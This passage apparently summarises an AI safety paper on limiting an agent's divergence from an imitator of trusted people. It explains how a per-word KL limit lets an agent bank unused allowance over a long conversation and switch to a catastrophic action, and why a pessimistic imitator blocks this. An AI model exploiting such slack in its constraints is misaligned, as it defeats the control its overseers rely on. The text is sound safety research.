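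Designers could set a tighter limit, but it would have to apply to the agent's whole lifetime, which would leave little room for improving on the imitator. A limit per word is looser, because over a long conversation the agent can accumulate enough unused allowance to make the switch. Limiting the total variation distance instead may be worse. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to the same set of outcomes. Under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the agent's utility, even if the imitator is perfect.

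The pessimistic imitator that the paper recommends instead closes this gap. It never gives an action a higher probability than the trusted people do, as long as the true model stays plausible. An agent within 10 bits of the imitator is therefore also within 10 bits of the people. In the example, the imitator would give the fatal door probability zero, so no finite allowance would let the agent open it. But nobody yet knows how to approximate such an imitator in practice. The paper expresses reluctance to recommend a collection of ordinary models as a substitute where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the collection covers every important way the people might behave.
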